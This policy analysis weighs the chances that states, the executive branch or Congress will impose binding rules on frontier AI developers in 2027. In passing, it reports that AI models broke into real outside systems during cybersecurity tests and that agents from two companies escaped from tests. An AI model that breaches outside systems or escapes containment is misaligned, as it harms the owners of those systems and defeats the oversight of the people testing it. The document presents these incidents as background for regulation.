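The veto is a serious threat. When Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in June, the White House was skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In September Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI, but his administration has since begun to press companies to accept outside auditors. Trump might sign a bill that wrote his own policy into law, particularly if he could take credit for it. He is less likely to sign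 one that gave his successors a large regulator or restricted what he could do.

A year ago, Obernolte was struggling to find a Democrat who would support a bill that displaced state laws. According to LawAI, he tried for months before Trahan agreed, partly because of what Mythos could do. The sponsors of the three new bills now need Republicans, and their bills offer companies no relief from state laws. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of them, although Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte.

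Committees could also fight over jurisdiction. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry shows it still pending in Energy and Commerce. The armed services, intelligence and judiciary committees would all have some claim to a bill that covered cyberattacks and liability.

A select committee on AI would be one way around this, but the standing committees would have to give up some of their power to it, and their chairs rarely want to. Its usefulness would depend largely on whether it could send bills to the floor. The House select committee on competition with China, created in 2023, can investigate and recommend but cannot report legislation. The House select committee created in 2002 to set up the Department of Homeland Security collected proposals from the standing committees and reported the bill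 itself, which became law within months. An AI committee without the power to report bills would mostly produce hearings, and might delay legislation by giving leaders a reason to wait for its report.

The annual defense bill may be the best way to get federal rules for frontier models through Congress. House Republicans thought it was the best way to pass preemption of state AI laws when they tried to attach it in 2025. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, which protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, and Congress overrode him within days. A short section on frontier models, such as a duty to report security breaches, could pass as part of the defense bill even if it would fail as a separate bill.

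### What the executive branch can do without a new law

In early June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Participating companies give the government access to a model before releasing it. By then, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

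On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, cutting off access for people who were not US citizens. Under export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Six days later, two Democrats and two Republicans, including Obernolte, asked the department what legal authority and technical evaluation it had relied on. They worried that the decision could set a significant precedent, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office.

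In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hashim and colleagues report that the force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They also say the administration's current approach in effect requires approval before release. If that is right, companies already face something close to what Schiff's bill would write into law.

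The case for this route is that it is quick and well informed. The government imposed the June controls within two months of Mythos's limited release, while a state bill may take a year to pass and another to take effect. Federal agencies can also test a model against classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, which California's emergency office cannot do.

It is less clear what would happen to a company that refused a safety audit. No statute plainly lets the White House make a private company hire an auditor. Companies probably cooperate because the government has other ways to put pressure on them. It is a large customer and could stop buying from them. It could also impose export controls, which carry up to 20 years in prison for violations, but those are meant to keep technology from foreigners and would be an awkward way to enforce an audit. Companies that have asked for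 regulation would also look bad if they refused.

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies, gives the government some power to demand information. President Joe Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold the states later adopted. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued. His own measures could be revoked just as quickly, and he could relax them for some companies but not others.

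### The European Union

American companies already face stricter rules in Europe. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Epoch AI counted about 18 models above the European threshold in May 2026, compared with three above the American one, and European officials can apply the same duties to smaller models. Developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect their systems. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, after their agents escaped from tests. A company that changes how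 it tests models for Europe will probably make the same change everywhere, since it usually trains one model for all its markets. It could instead delay the model's release in Europe or not release it there.

### Whether the algorithmic accountability record applies

The four failures of the Algorithmic Accountability Act may be a poor guide to the prospects for frontier rules, because the politics differ in some ways. The accountability bills would have covered thousands of companies, while the strictest part of the FRONTIER Act would cover about five. Most other businesses would pay nothing and might gain, because they are the likely victims of a cyberattack by a badly controlled model.

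A weak law also works better when there are so few companies to watch. Outsiders could not tell which New York City employers needed an audit, but the companies that build frontier models are well known, and a journalist could quickly find out whether one of them had failed to publish its framework. But Olson's theory predicts that five rich companies will organize more easily than thousands of employers, although the split between Anthropic and Leading the Future's donors has so far limited that advantage.

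National security changes the politics more. Republicans who saw impact assessments as red tape may see a model that can hack power companies as a matter of defense. National security also gives the executive branch a role it never had over hiring software, where the most relevant agency, the EEOC, mostly sued employers after alleged violations.

Security incidents involving AI models also caused alarm in 2026. That summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests because a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the act, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill and pushed for a markup in September. His concern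 came from an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing leaders for a vote on their bill. They had introduced it a year earlier. The bill would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

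This was the closest Congress has come on AI to the "holy heck moment" that Mark Warner described, but it had not produced a law by early December. On September 10, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bipartisan safety bill within a week. In December, Hashim and colleagues listed three serious frontier bills, none of which came from those Senate talks. Three months that included an election are too short to prove that the alarm made no difference, but the usual obstacles in Congress were clearly still holding up legislation.

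The dispute over state laws also extends to frontier models. State frontier laws are so alike that companies have even less reason to support a federal floor for these models than for hiring software. Each party can still block the other's version of a federal law.

The best precedent for passing a federal bill on frontier models may be the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which was narrow. The closest equivalent would require a developer to notify the government and the victim within 72 hours if its model broke into someone's system. Few members of Congress would want to vote against that. A licensing system is much more like the Algorithmic Accountability Act, since it would require a new regulator and impose requirements on companies before any harm occurred.

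### The three routes in 2027

States are the most likely source of new binding rules in 2027. Three have already acted, New York's law starts on January 1, and California is considering a stronger package. There is perhaps an 85% chance that at least one state will pass a new frontier law or significantly strengthen an existing one. A new law will probably resemble SB 53 with audits added, as in Illinois. The moratorium on self-improving AI is the part of the California package least likely to survive. Lawsuits could delay enforcement, as in Colorado, but a duty to publish a safety framework is easier to defend than Colorado's 2024 act was.

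The executive branch ranks second, with perhaps an even chance of imposing another measure like the June export controls, with legal penalties for developers who break it. It will probably affect when companies release their strongest models more than the states will, so it should rank first for someone who cares mainly about release timing. It ranks lower here because its auditor deadline seems to rest on pressure and because one person can reverse the whole policy.

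Congress is the least likely of the three sources to produce rules, with perhaps a one in six chance of enacting binding duties for frontier developers during the year. That is still far better than the Algorithmic Accountability Act's chances ever were. If Congress does act, it will most likely pass a narrow reporting rule as part of a larger bill, and anything like the SAFE AI Act is very unlikely. A broad federal law would matter more than anything the other two sources are likely to do.

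These percentages are rough judgments, and several events with known dates should change them.

| Date | Event | What would change the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Deadline for frontier developers to hire outside auditors | A company that ignored it without consequences would weaken the executive route; a penalty that held up in court would put that route first |
| January 2027 | New York's law takes effect, and California's yearly incident summaries begin | A long list of serious incidents would help supporters of stricter laws everywhere |
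| January 2027 | The new Congress meets and sponsors reintroduce their bills | Obernolte or a senior Senate Republican as a cosponsor would raise the odds of a federal law, especially with the White House's support |
| October 2027 | Deadline for California's governor to sign or veto the year's bills | A signature on the December package would be strong evidence against the CSIS finding |
| December 2027 | Congress finishes the annual defense bill | Probably the last good chance for a federal rule before the 2028 election year |

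A disaster would matter more than any of these dates. If a model contributed to deaths, or shut down a hospital system for a week, the executive branch would almost certainly respond first, because it could act the same day. Congress might follow within months, and 60 senators might agree to a bill that had seemed impossible. State legislatures would be slowest, since many meet for only part of the year.
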